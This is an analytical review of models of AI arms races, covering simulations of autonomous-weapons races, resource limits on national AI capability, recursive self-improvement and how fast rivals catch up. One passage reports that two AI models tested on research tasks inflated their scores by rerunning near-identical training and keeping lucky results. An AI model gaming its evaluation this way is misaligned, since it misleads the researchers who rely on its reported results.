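Cheaper weapons are the most obvious change, since a small AI-guided drone costs far less than a crewed aircraft. In the planning example, halving the weight on cost from 0.25 to 0.125 raises k from 0.20 to about 0.22, and both states settle at 200 units instead of 100. Cheaper arms also leave less room for error, because a runaway race now starts if both states overestimate each other by 12.5 per cent, rather than 25 per cent. These results assume that x counts weapons. If x measures spending, it might hardly change while the number of drones doubles.

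AI may also make arms harder to count. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists AI's digital and hard-to-detect nature among its differences from nuclear technology. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but not a software update that makes a thousand existing drones better at finding targets. Kreutzer argues that uncertainty and fear push governments towards overestimating the adversary and underestimating themselves. If that holds for AI, poorer information about a rival's arms raises reactivity. But poorer information could also lead a state to underestimate its rival and arm less.

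The effect of faster obsolescence depends on what the restraint parameter, a, represents. Smith gives three readings: fatigue, the speed at which a state adjusts to a desired level, and bureaucratic inertia. If a includes wear and obsolescence, and AI raises it from 0.25 to 0.30, the resting level in the first example falls from 100 to 50, and the race looks calmer. But a state that wants a fixed number of working drones will replace outdated ones, which means buying half its force every year if drones last two years. A defence contractor at one of Kreutzer's workshops made a similar point about nuclear weapons, many of which he saw as replacements and critics saw as escalation. I think the replacement assumption is safer for drones, since armies at war don't let their stocks run down because the models are out of date.

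Weapons with increasing returns to scale, where each addition is worth more than the last, might also change the shape of the equations. Smith reports that Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued that such weapons should end the use of Richardson's approach. These weapons can create several levels at which an arms race could settle, and arms control might then move both sides from a high level to a low one. AI software could be a weapon of this kind, because copying it costs almost nothing once somebody has paid to develop it.

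### Is it an arms race?

Smith defines arms races as enduring rivalries between pairs of hostile powers that lead them to compete in acquiring military capability. AI competition as a whole fits this definition poorly. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to agree that this competition isn't an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon. They accept that it could include an arms race in military uses of AI.

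Some models of "the AI race" don't include weapons. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024) cites Richardson as an inspiration, but its five countries invest to gain market share, and its numbers are invented. Other researchers borrow from models of patent races, in which the first to finish wins a prize, whereas an arms race has no finish line, as the historian Joseph Maiolo points out.

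Calling a build-up an arms race also implies something about motive. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, who study Greece and Turkey, argue that motivation turns a mutual build-up into an arms race, and that it is hard to capture in data. In Richardson's terms, two states are racing only if k and l are well above zero, so that each would buy less if the other did. That is plausible for drones and jammers on a contested border, but much less so for commercial data centres, which cloud companies build mainly for their customers. "Arms race" is therefore a reasonable name for competition between hostile states in fielded military AI, but a misleading one for AI development as a whole. *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (2024), which presents a simulation that builds on Richardson's work, keeps to the narrower subject and adopts a set of conditions for what counts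 as an arms race.

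## A simulated race in autonomous weapons

Laura Wilmes and Rob van Waas of TNO, a Dutch applied research institute that advises the armed forces, present a simulation in the NATO paper *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*. Wilmes first built the model for a master's thesis at TU Delft, *Modelling a race for autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023). Few other system dynamics models quantify a race in military AI.

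The model contains two fictitious nations. Nation A, the hegemon, starts with a larger economy, a larger force and better technology. Nation B is poorer but grows faster. Both buy autonomous systems, such as drones and ground robots that need little human control. Wilmes wanted to know when these purchases turn into an arms race and what the two governments, or a third party, could do about it.

### Three linked parts

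The build-up part of the model extends Kreutzer's workshop model, in which each nation buys weapons to reach a target based on its rival's arms. In the extended version, each nation's estimate of its rival's autonomous systems lags by three to nine months and can be up to 25 per cent too high or too low. New systems take two to ten years to arrive.

Kreutzer's participants chose each nation's desired margin of superiority themselves. In Wilmes's model, the computer recalculates this margin during the run by comparing the two nations' autonomous systems, personnel and other weapons. As a simplified example, suppose B has 1,000 systems, A estimates that each is 20 per cent more effective than its own, and the nations are otherwise equal. A then wants about 1,200 systems, or 1,320 if it overestimates B's numbers by 10 per cent.

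The technology part computes how effective the systems are from their level of autonomy and the quality of their components, such as chips and sensors. Each nation gives the two its own weights. Both rise along an S-shaped curve that the modeller sets in advance. Only new systems have the latest technology, so the quality of a fleet is an average over old and new purchases. Suppose nation A has 3,000 systems at level 2, nation B has 500 at level 1, and each buys 500 at level 6. A's average rises to 2.6 and B's to 3.5. Wilmes and van Waas give this as a reason a rising nation can overtake a hegemon with a large, older fleet.

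The planning part of the model covers funding. Each nation starts by spending between 1 and 5 per cent of GDP on defence, and some of that goes to autonomous systems. If that money doesn't cover the target, the nation spends less on other weapons and raises the share of GDP that goes to defence. It also pays for the people who operate and maintain its systems, though systems with more autonomy need fewer operators.

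Personnel cost money, and the rival counts them as part of a nation's strength. A nation that buys more drones also hires more people, which raises its rival's desired margin and leads the rival to buy more drones and hire more people too. This reinforcing loop adds to the one in Kreutzer's model.

Wilmes also represents ethics through personnel requirements. She assumes that A insists on more human control, so A needs more operators per system and trains them for longer. The table gives the ranges for some of the model's parameters.

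| Parameter | Nation A | Nation B |
|---|---|---|
| GDP at the start | $2–20 trillion | $0.8–2 trillion |
| GDP growth per year | 1–7% | 5–10% |
| Autonomous systems at the start | 1,000–5,000 | 100–1,500 |
| Other weapons at the start | 100,000–200,000 | 10,000–150,000 |
| Service life of autonomous systems | 20–30 years | 5–25 years |
| Time to change the desired margin | 0.7–2 years | 0.7–2 years |
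| Estimate of rival's systems, relative to the truth | 0.75–1.25 | 0.75–1.25 |
| Basic number of operators per system | 0.5–10 | 0.01–2 |
| Cost per member of personnel | $50,000–250,000 | $10,000–100,000 |

Wilmes based the ranges for GDP, defence budgets, training costs and initial stocks on data on countries of different sizes. The ranges for delays, service lives, biases and numbers of operators are estimates, made partly in discussion with experts who all worked in defence and were based in the Netherlands. Wilmes introduces the subject with the US-China rivalry, but China's economy is many times larger than the $2 trillion upper limit for B.

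### Five thousand runs

The thesis lists 66 uncertain parameters. Testing every combination of one high and one low value for each would take about 70 billion billion runs. Wilmes instead ran the model 5,000 times, each time for 30 simulated years in steps of 1/256 of a year, and chose the parameter values by Latin Hypercube sampling. This method divides each parameter's range into 5,000 equal slices, draws one value from each slice, and combines the values of different parameters at random. Every slice therefore gets exactly one run, whereas plain random draws would leave about 37 per cent of the slices empty. The 5,000 runs still cover only a tiny part of the possible combinations.

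Wilmes counts a run as an arms race if either nation's defence spending, as a share of its GDP, rises by more than 50 per cent within five years. The threshold comes from the political scientist Paul Diehl. Another scholar, William Caspary, set three conditions for an arms race: a state perceives itself as militarily insecure, it has grievances, and arming burdens its economy. The threshold stands in for the third condition, but it is a crude measure of the burden. A nation that goes from 1 to just over 1.5 per cent of GDP in five years would count as racing, although it still spends very little.

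### How often races occur, and who wins them

About 40 per cent of the runs ended in a race, which contradicts the statement in Wilmes and van Waas's abstract that "most simulation runs lead to arms races". Both nations passed the threshold in 79 per cent of the races, only A in 9 per cent, and only B in 13 per cent (figures are rounded).

The sampling treats every value in a range as equally likely, and Wilmes acknowledges that the results therefore can't separate probable futures from improbable ones. This means the figure of 40 per cent doesn't estimate how likely a real race is. The figure also depends on how wide the ranges are, since 75 per cent of runs were races in a test with values as low as half the minimum and as high as double the maximum. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites the analyst Paul Scharre, who argues that military spending on AI is far below the abnormal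 growth rates of real arms races.

Many of the simulated races are also implausible. In 29 per cent of all runs, at least one nation's defence spending exceeds 46 per cent of GDP, a level that Wilmes treats as extreme, and all of these runs count as races. Only about 11 per cent of runs have a race at less extreme levels of spending. Spending can climb this high because the model includes the wear on arms that Richardson counted as a restraint, but not their expense. The cost of arms never slows a nation's economy, and no government decides that it can't afford to continue.

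Wilmes argues that the model is still useful because it is meant to find the conditions for races, not to predict their cost. But about two thirds of the races she draws these conditions from are runs with extreme spending. The conditions may therefore mostly be those that cause runaway spending in a model without a budget limit.

The nation with the higher score at year 30 wins the run. A nation's score is its number of autonomous systems multiplied by their average effectiveness. A wins 50 per cent of runs without a race. It wins 22 per cent of races that involve both nations, 24 per cent of races that only A drives and 32 per cent of races that only B drives. Wilmes and van Waas report that A wins 26 per cent of races overall, which is the unweighted average of these three figures. Since most races involve both nations, the correct figure is 24 per cent, as in the thesis.

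Wilmes concludes that A should stay out of races and B should start them, but this doesn't follow from the results because the runs with and without races have different parameter values. For example, B's AI develops faster in the runs with races, which would hurt A's chances even if nobody raced. A better test would be to run the same 5,000 sets of values again with A's reaction to B switched off. If A then won more often, staying out would be good advice.

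### What separates races from calm

Wilmes first looked for the conditions that lead to races with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which searches for a region of the parameter space, called a box, where a chosen outcome is common. PRIM starts with a box that contains every run. It then repeatedly cuts a thin slice off the range of one parameter, each time choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of races among the remaining runs. The analyst judges the box by its density (the share of its runs that are races) and its coverage (the share of all races that it contains). A smaller box usually has a higher density but a lower coverage.

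PRIM found a box, defined by four parameters, in which both nations change their desired margins quickly, B starts with few weapons of all kinds, and B slightly overestimates A's systems. The box's density, the share of its simulation runs that were races, was about 85 per cent, but it contained at most a quarter of the races. For races that only one nation drives, the density never exceeded 30 per cent, which Wilmes considers little better than guessing.

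She therefore also compared the average value of each parameter in runs with and without races. Races were more common when:

- both nations took less time to change their desired margins;
- B started with fewer weapons and hired fewer people to run its autonomous systems;
- B's AI developed faster;
- A started by spending more on autonomous systems and its economy grew faster.

Comparing averages can miss interactions between parameters. For instance, fast reactions might matter only when B's technology is good. The result for A's economy also conflicts with the abstract of the NATO paper, which lists a strong hegemonic economy among the conditions that prevent races. The thesis found slower growth in A only in the most extreme races.

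The effect of reaction time depends partly on how a race is defined. If two identical nations each want 10 per cent more arms than the other, and each adjusts its arms with a reaction time of T years, both arsenals grow at a rate of 0.1/T per year. When T is 0.7 years, they grow by 14 per cent a year and double in five years. When T is two years, they grow by 5 per cent a year, or 28 per cent in five years. If spending as a share of GDP rises at the same rate as arms, only the faster pair meets the definition of a race, but the slower pair will have 4.5 times its original arms after 30 years.

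Wilmes suggests that a third party could prevent races by persuading both nations to react more slowly. Slower reactions might only turn a race into a build-up too gradual to count as a race. That would still give governments more time to negotiate, but the model doesn't include negotiation. The finding is compatible with Faria and Martynyuk's proof that a long delay can destabilise an arms race. Their delay makes a state react to old information, whereas Wilmes's reaction time mainly sets how fast a nation moves towards its goal.

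Perception bias has a similar problem, because its effect depends on the choice of range. In Wilmes's runs, a nation is as likely to underestimate its rival's systems as to overestimate them, and the same is true of its own systems. If both nations only want parity, as in the simplified version of Kreutzer's model, and differ only in their biases, then biases drawn this way push arms up in half of the runs and down in the other half. If Kreutzer was right that fear makes governments overestimate their rivals, the ranges should be skewed toward overestimating them, and races would be more frequent.

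Procurement speed and the number of operators per system mainly affect who wins. A won races when it bought autonomous systems faster than B. In the races that B won, A generally needed even more operators per system than usual.

### Choosing a policy

Wilmes compared policies with robust decision making, a method for when nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the possible futures. The analyst tests every policy in the same wide range of futures and looks for one with little regret. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. In the earlier choice between jammers and shelters, if the enemy doesn't adapt, the jammers stop 60 per cent of attacks and the shelters 40, so choosing shelters has a regret of 20 percentage points. If the enemy does adapt, the jammers stop 17 per cent and the shelters still 40, so choosing jammers has a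 regret of 23 points. A ministry that wants to minimise its largest possible regret would buy shelters. The analyst then searches for the futures in which the preferred policy fails and for another policy that does better in them.

Wilmes ran 1,000 simulations for each policy. Some policies are agreements that cap the autonomy of both nations' systems at level 5 of a ten-level scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At that level, a computer carries out its own plan once a human approves it. The cap applies from the start, from year 15, or once either nation reaches level 5.

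The others are what Wilmes and van Waas call influencing strategies, in which A obstructs B's programme:

- **Funding.** Once B has as many autonomous systems as A, A blocks B's funding for new ones, for example through a campaign that accuses B's military of building "killer robots".
- **Quality.** Once B's systems are as effective as A's, A cuts off B's access to critical components and skilled researchers, for example by imposing sanctions or offering the researchers better jobs.
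- **Combined.** A does both.

The last column of the table combines the two before it, weighted by how often races occur.

| Policy | Runs with a race | A wins, with a race | A wins, without a race | A wins, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap from the start | 24% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap from year 15 | 30% | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap once a nation reaches level 5 | 32% | 10% | 48% | 36% |
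| Quality strategy | 35% | 18% | 54% | 41% |
| Funding strategy | 14% | 54% | 68% | 66% |
| Combined strategy | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| Combined strategy by both nations | 0% | none occur | 97% | 97% |

Wilmes and van Waas print a shorter table, with one row for all the caps. The figures in that row are the averages of the three versions, with races in 29 per cent of runs, of which A wins 12 per cent.

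### The case against a cap

Wilmes and van Waas argue that a cap on autonomy may be counterproductive. Nations that can't compete on quality compete on numbers, and because systems with less autonomy need more operators, they also race to recruit. The authors write that this "exacerbates arms races" in the model. But every version of the cap made races less frequent, and a cap from the start reduced their share from 40 to 24 per cent. The remaining races could be larger or more expensive, but neither publication gives figures for this.

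The other argument, that the cap hurts A, doesn't account for the fall in the number of races. A wins only 10 to 15 per cent of the races under a cap, but over all runs it wins 40 per cent of the time with a cap from the start, the same as with no policy. Wilmes reports that A wins 33 per cent of the time with a cap from year 15, and says that A loses far more often under a cap. Her figure is the unweighted average of A's wins with a race (15 per cent) and without one (50 per cent), although 70 per cent of the runs had no race. Weighted by the number of runs, the figure is 40 per cent. In the simulation, A therefore has a reason to favour an early cap, which prevents two fifths of the races without changing A's overall chance of winning.

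Only the cap that starts once a nation reaches level 5 lowers A's overall chance, from 40 to 36 per cent. That drop is not much larger than the random variation expected from 1,000 runs, about three percentage points either way. Delays also weaken this cap. In one run it took effect in year 24, when AI development already allowed level 7.

All of these results assume that both nations obey the cap. Wilmes doubts that they would, because inspectors can't count autonomy and armies can quickly adapt civilian products. These doubts are a better argument against the cap than the simulation results. Another weakness is that the model treats each step on the autonomy scale as an equal gain in effectiveness. Going from level 1 to level 2 means that a computer that had offered no help begins to offer options, but going from 9 to 10 changes little except whether the computer ever informs a human.

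### Obstruction that is free and always works

The combined strategy looks much better, largely because of the model's assumptions. A's actions against B cost nothing, always succeed and provoke no reaction beyond the arms race itself. The model defines a race as a sharp rise in spending, and the funding strategy stops B from buying new systems, so it nearly rules out races by assumption. When both nations use the combined strategy, no run contains a race, which Wilmes writes is to be expected because each nation prevents the other from building up. A then wins 97 per cent of the time because it started ahead.

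The result would be much weaker if the strategy sometimes failed. If it worked fully in half of the cases and had no effect in the others, races would occur in 25 per cent of runs, about as many as under a cap from the start, and A would win 62 or 63 per cent of the time. The result would be worse still if failure made B angrier. The thesis notes that, despite export sanctions, Dutch chips have turned up in Iranian drones that Russia used against Ukraine, which is a reason to expect failures.

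As a side effect of the combined strategy, B alone drives 46 per cent of the races that remain, compared with 13 per cent when there is no policy. Without good components and researchers, B's systems are less autonomous and need more operators, so in about 7 per cent of runs B hires heavily and its defence spending jumps around the fourth year. In another run, A blocks B's funding each time B's fleet overtakes A's and lifts the block when B's fleet shrinks, and B's fleet rises and falls four times.

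Wilmes and van Waas acknowledge that the consequences of such interference could outweigh the benefit of avoiding a race. Exposure could damage A's reputation and worsen tensions. The cost of the operations would arguably also count as defence spending. They conclude that the best strategy is a combination of regulation and influencing, but their runs tested only a combination of the two influencing strategies.

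### Human control as a pure cost

The paper suggests that A might have to reconsider its ethical standards if they seriously impede its ability to compete. The model could hardly lead to any other conclusion, because its operators need pay and training but don't prevent accidents, mistaken attacks or unwanted escalation. If they did, a nation with more operators might lose fewer of its own systems, or give its rival fewer reasons to arm.

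At the midpoints of the ranges, A needs 5.25 operators per system at $150,000 each and B needs about one at $55,000, so A pays roughly 14 times as much for operators per system. The true ratio between any two countries is unknown, and the assumed ratio strongly favours B. A modeller could test the conclusion by giving both nations the same ranges and checking whether B still won most of the races.

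*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) offers a starting point for a model in which operators also bring benefits. It presents a system dynamics model of how a soldier and an AI system learn to work together, including how similarly they understand the situation and whether the soldier's trust matches the system's competence. The model doesn't include a rival, so it can't be used on its own to study arms races.

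### War, trade and diplomacy

The model also leaves out war, diplomacy, allies, domestic unrest and the difference between offensive and defensive weapons. Economic growth and AI progress follow fixed paths. Wilmes justifies the fixed path for AI by arguing that civilian demand drives much of the research. That argument is reasonable for AI in general, but the fixed path means that an arms race can't speed up military AI in the model, and that a government can't catch up by spending more on research.

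In Wilmes's first sketch of the model, trade between the nations made each seem less threatening to the other, which created balancing loops, and made both richer, which created reinforcing ones. She removed trade because rivals don't sell each other autonomous weapons. But the balancing loops came from economic interdependence in general, which would include trade in cars and food. Without trade or diplomacy in the model, a nation that feels threatened can only arm or, in the policy runs, obstruct its rival, so the model probably exaggerates how often tension leads to a race.

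The model leaves out war, so a nation "wins" by having the most effective fleet after 30 years, whether or not it is any safer. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, partly fills this gap with a game-theoretic model of two major powers in confrontation over a third country, though it doesn't simulate how their arsenals grow. It concludes that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, lowering the economic costs or raising the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is certain. It also found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention. This is some evidence against the worry that machines will make war more popular by replacing soldiers, but it comes from one scenario in one country.

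### Later models

No later published simulation appears to model a race in autonomous weapons over time. *A fuzzy systems approach to modeling the US-China arms race* (2024) combines differential equations with fuzzy logic, which can represent vague judgements such as "fairly threatening", but it covers the arms race between the two countries in general. *A mathematical model of arm races* and the 2026 work by Faria and Martynyuk also cover arms races in general. Faria and Martynyuk's work still helps to explain why spending in Wilmes's runs sometimes oscillates and sometimes rises steeply. They show that an arms race with delays can settle into lasting cycles, which they call a chronic arms race, or become a "powder keg" that escalates explosively, depending on how each side's hostility grows with the other's arms.

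*AI Sovereignty* is the closest candidate for a successor to Wilmes's model. It includes the resources and investment that Wilmes takes as given, but so far it has only a causal structure. Data and equations are planned for a later simulation.

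## How AI capability grows and spreads

In Wilmes's simulation, military AI improves along a path the modeller sets in advance. In *AI Sovereignty*, Timothy Clancy of the University of Maryland and Asmeret Naugle of Sandia National Laboratories instead examine what a country needs to keep improving its AI. Their model is still only a diagram, so the curves in the paper show the behaviour they expect, not calculated results.

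### Resources as limits

Clancy and Naugle calculate a nation's computing power by adding up its data centres, which are made up of cabinets. Each cabinet holds 32 accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. They chose the cabinet as the smallest unit because its size changes little while the chips inside it improve.

A nation needs electricity, water, buildings and skilled workers to raise the total, and training new models also takes data. The paper lists a data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, as having computing power equal to about 472,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It draws 751 megawatts and cost about $24 billion. The paper's formula implies that its cooling uses about 458,000 litres of water an hour.

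Each input has a loop that system dynamics modellers call growth and underinvestment. For example, more accelerators need more electricity, and the shortage prompts investment in power supply, which allows further growth. But the new supply arrives after a delay. If it comes too late, the shortage drives demand away, which weakens the case for investing. A country can then settle well below the level it could have reached.

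The delays differ between inputs, so a country can have plenty of one and too little of another. For example, a country might have 100,000 accelerators and enough electricity for 400,000. If its accelerators double every year and its electricity supply grows by 20 per cent a year, electricity runs short after 2.7 years, and growth in working accelerators then drops from 100 per cent a year to 20 per cent. Starting with twice as much electricity would postpone the shortage by only 16 months.

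Clancy and Naugle expect growth in AI capability to be S-shaped, levelling off as resources run short. A country can postpone this by renting foreign data centres, using foreign models or recruiting workers from abroad.

They propose four measures of national power in AI: available computing power, and the number of frontier models a nation has in the latest generation, in the last three generations, and in all generations. The idea comes from air power, where a few modern fighters don't make up for a lack of depth and experience. The number of frontier models needed to produce a new generation is a parameter, which they set at five and call arbitrary.

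Sovereignty is the share of a nation's computing power and models that comes from its own sources, from 0 to 1. It is a poor goal on its own because it can rise when a nation loses computing power. For example, a nation that owns one unit of computing power and rents another from abroad has a sovereignty of 0.5. If the foreign supplier cuts it off, its sovereignty rises to 1, but its computing power falls by half.

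### What an adversary can attack

A rival can try to reduce any resource that a nation can expand. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The damage caused outages in the region. About a month later Iran threatened American technology companies and the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates but didn't carry out those threats. Clancy and Naugle also list cyberattacks, interference with supply chains, and campaigns that stir up local opposition to data centres or to the power and water projects that serve them.

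In the illustration above, if a rival destroys a quarter of the country's accelerators while electricity is plentiful, the country replaces them in five months because its stock doubles every year. If the rival destroys a quarter of the electricity supply once electricity is the limiting input, recovery takes 19 months, assuming repairs go no faster than normal construction. This suggests that a rival would do the most damage by attacking whichever input is both scarce and slow to replace, and that input can change from year to year.

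### The growth rate is uncertain

Simulating the diagram requires numerical values, and the paper's supplement shows how much these depend on the choice of statistic. It uses a dataset of notable AI models from the research group Epoch AI. Between 2024 and 2025, the computing power used to train the median model in the dataset rose by a factor of 1.35, while the mean rose by a factor of about 6.5 and the largest training run was 13 times as large as the year before. An estimate based on hardware spending gives annual growth by a factor of 2.4 to 3.0. Over five years, annual growth by a factor of 1.35 would multiply computing power by 4.5, while a factor of 3.0 would multiply it by 243.

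For frontier capability, the largest models matter more than the median, which reflects many small academic systems. The paper's starting value for 2026 is the 2025 median, about 1/120 the size of that year's largest training run. A simulation that used this value would need correcting before its results could apply to frontier models.

They check one part of the arithmetic against real training runs. The calculated training times range from 0.69 to 1.76 times the reported ones, with an average of 1.05. That is reasonably accurate for converting computing power into training time, but the check doesn't test how fast computing power will grow.

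The diagram also leaves out improvements in training methods. A nation in the model can advance only by acquiring more resources, so the model omits the feedback loop that could matter most, in which AI helps to invent better AI.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Let C be frontier capability. A simple equation for this loop is

dC/dt = g × C^φ

g is the yearly gain at the start, when C is 1. φ is the strength of the feedback, so when capability rises by 1 per cent, the yearly gain rises by φ per cent. If φ is zero, better AI doesn't help research and capability grows by the same amount every year. Better AI speeds up research, which raises φ, but new ideas may get harder to find, which lowers it. The table is an illustration and uses g = 0.5.

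| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.00 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 7.39 | no limit |

With φ above 1, the equation makes capability infinite at a definite date, which is impossible, so it must be missing a limit such as electricity. A more practical difficulty is that the three versions differ by only 14 per cent after one year, which noisy measurements could easily hide, but by a factor of five by year three. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 entry by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham in METR's *Notes*, discusses a more detailed model of whether such feedback could sustain itself. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

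### Is the loop already running?

Some of the best evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection. Its prediction error is measured by log-perplexity, or loss, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced major results in mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

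The loss fell slowly on average, but unevenly. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, about the total that a rate of 0.022 a year gives for the whole period before the break. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

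OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, not to the loop. It says automation played a smaller part, though AI has contributed to the design of its most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more specific explanation, that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the acceleration is temporary, and a model that extended it for a decade would badly overestimate growth.

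Loss also misses a large part of capability. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four other measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Such a method can speed up progress even if AI didn't help invent it.

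The strongest evidence for the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It saw no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

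Anthropic staff who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, far more than 1.9. Both figures can be right. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole takes 54 per cent of the original time, so research goes only 1.8 times as fast. A large increase in output can also imply a smaller uplift. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this implies an uplift for individual researchers of more than two.

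### The evidence against

AI still does poorly when it has to do research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15 per cent after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable's method gave no real improvement. Both models inflated their scores by repeating near-identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones, which Fable said it did "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still didn't match the human method.

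AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a second test, in which agents worked on two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had posed the questions rejected both resulting papers.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test that compares the cost of AI and human work. Volunteers have been competing since 2024 to train a small language model as fast as possible, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent of speed costs about $2,500 of human work. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for the same task. The models were better value than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. The two best models gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent in speed. All six are older than the models behind METR's findings at Anthropic, and they started from a record that people had already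 improved 78 times.

All three tests measure AI working alone, whereas METR assessed people working with AI and found that people still direct the research at Anthropic. A modeller can therefore reasonably include the loop now, before research is fully automated. OpenAI thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, by analogy with its models' results in mathematics, but concedes that AI research relies more on experiments than mathematics does. Experiments need computing power, so the resource limits in Clancy and Naugle's diagram would restrain this loop too.

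The size of φ remains unknown even if METR's estimate is exactly right. Suppose research became 1.9 times as fast entirely because of better AI. If capability rose by half over the same period, φ is 1.6. If it tripled, φ is 0.6. How much capability rose depends on the scale used to measure it, and there is no agreed scale, so the same speedup is compatible with both runaway and non-runaway growth.

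### Why a follower's lag settles

Growth at the frontier affects the balance between states only through how fast others catch up. Let L be the leader's capability and F the follower's. The simplest assumption is that the follower closes its gap at a constant rate d:

dF/dt = d × (L − F)

The closing rate d can be above 1 per year. If d is 2 per year, the follower closes about a sixth of the current gap each month. If the leader gains v units of capability a year, the gap widens at a rate of v and narrows at a rate of d times its size, so it stops changing when it equals v/d. The leader takes 1/d years to gain v/d units, so the follower is then 1/d years behind.

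| Leader's gain per year (v) | Closing rate (d) | Gap in capability | Diffusion lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 6 months |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 year |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 6 months |

Halving d doubles both the lag and the gap. Doubling the leader's speed doubles the gap but does not change the lag, so an analyst who tracks only the lag would miss the widening gap. In OpenAI's loss figures, a six-month lag is a difference of 0.011 in loss at the slow rate and 0.078 at the fast rate. The larger difference equals the progress made in three and a half years at the slow rate.

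The lag can shrink for a while as the gap grows. If the leader in the first row suddenly doubles its speed, the follower's lag dips from six months to about four and a half and then returns to six. The gap grows throughout, from 5 units towards 10. A shorter lag therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the balance of power is shifting towards the follower.

The formula assumes that the leader gains a constant number of units a year. If the leader instead grows exponentially at a continuous rate r, the lag settles at a shorter value, ln(1 + r/d)/r. With d = 2 and r = 1, the leader ends up 1.5 times as capable as the follower, and the lag is about five months. The modeller has to decide which capability scale suits the question before estimating d from a measured lag.

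### From the leader to a rival state

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. An average lag of seven months corresponds to a closing rate of about 1.7 per year. The estimate compares published models, but companies hold their best ones back. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic was using three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October 2026. If a company withholds its best model for three months, a rival seven months behind the published frontier is actually ten months behind.

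Export controls are meant to lower d. The ban on selling advanced chips to China lowers it slowly, because the chips already there keep working. Chinese companies had also been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and those chips never became part of China's own stock. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Refusing a licence lowers d faster than the sales ban does, because a rental can end as soon as the provider complies.

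The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Longer intervals alone would add about three months to the lag, because a company's latest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months and six months old if it releases one every year. If the closing rate also halved, the seven-month lag would become fourteen. The forecast describes the worst case and comes from a company that the rule would hurt.

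Chip restrictions may reduce the computing power China gets from each megawatt of electricity. In Clancy and Naugle's list of eleven large data centres, the only Chinese one, Alibaba's in Zhangbei, has computing power equal to 355 H100 chips per megawatt, while the ten American ones average 669. A country with weaker chips can make up for them by using more electricity. But one Chinese centre is little evidence, and a Google centre in Oklahoma has slightly less computing power per megawatt than Alibaba's.

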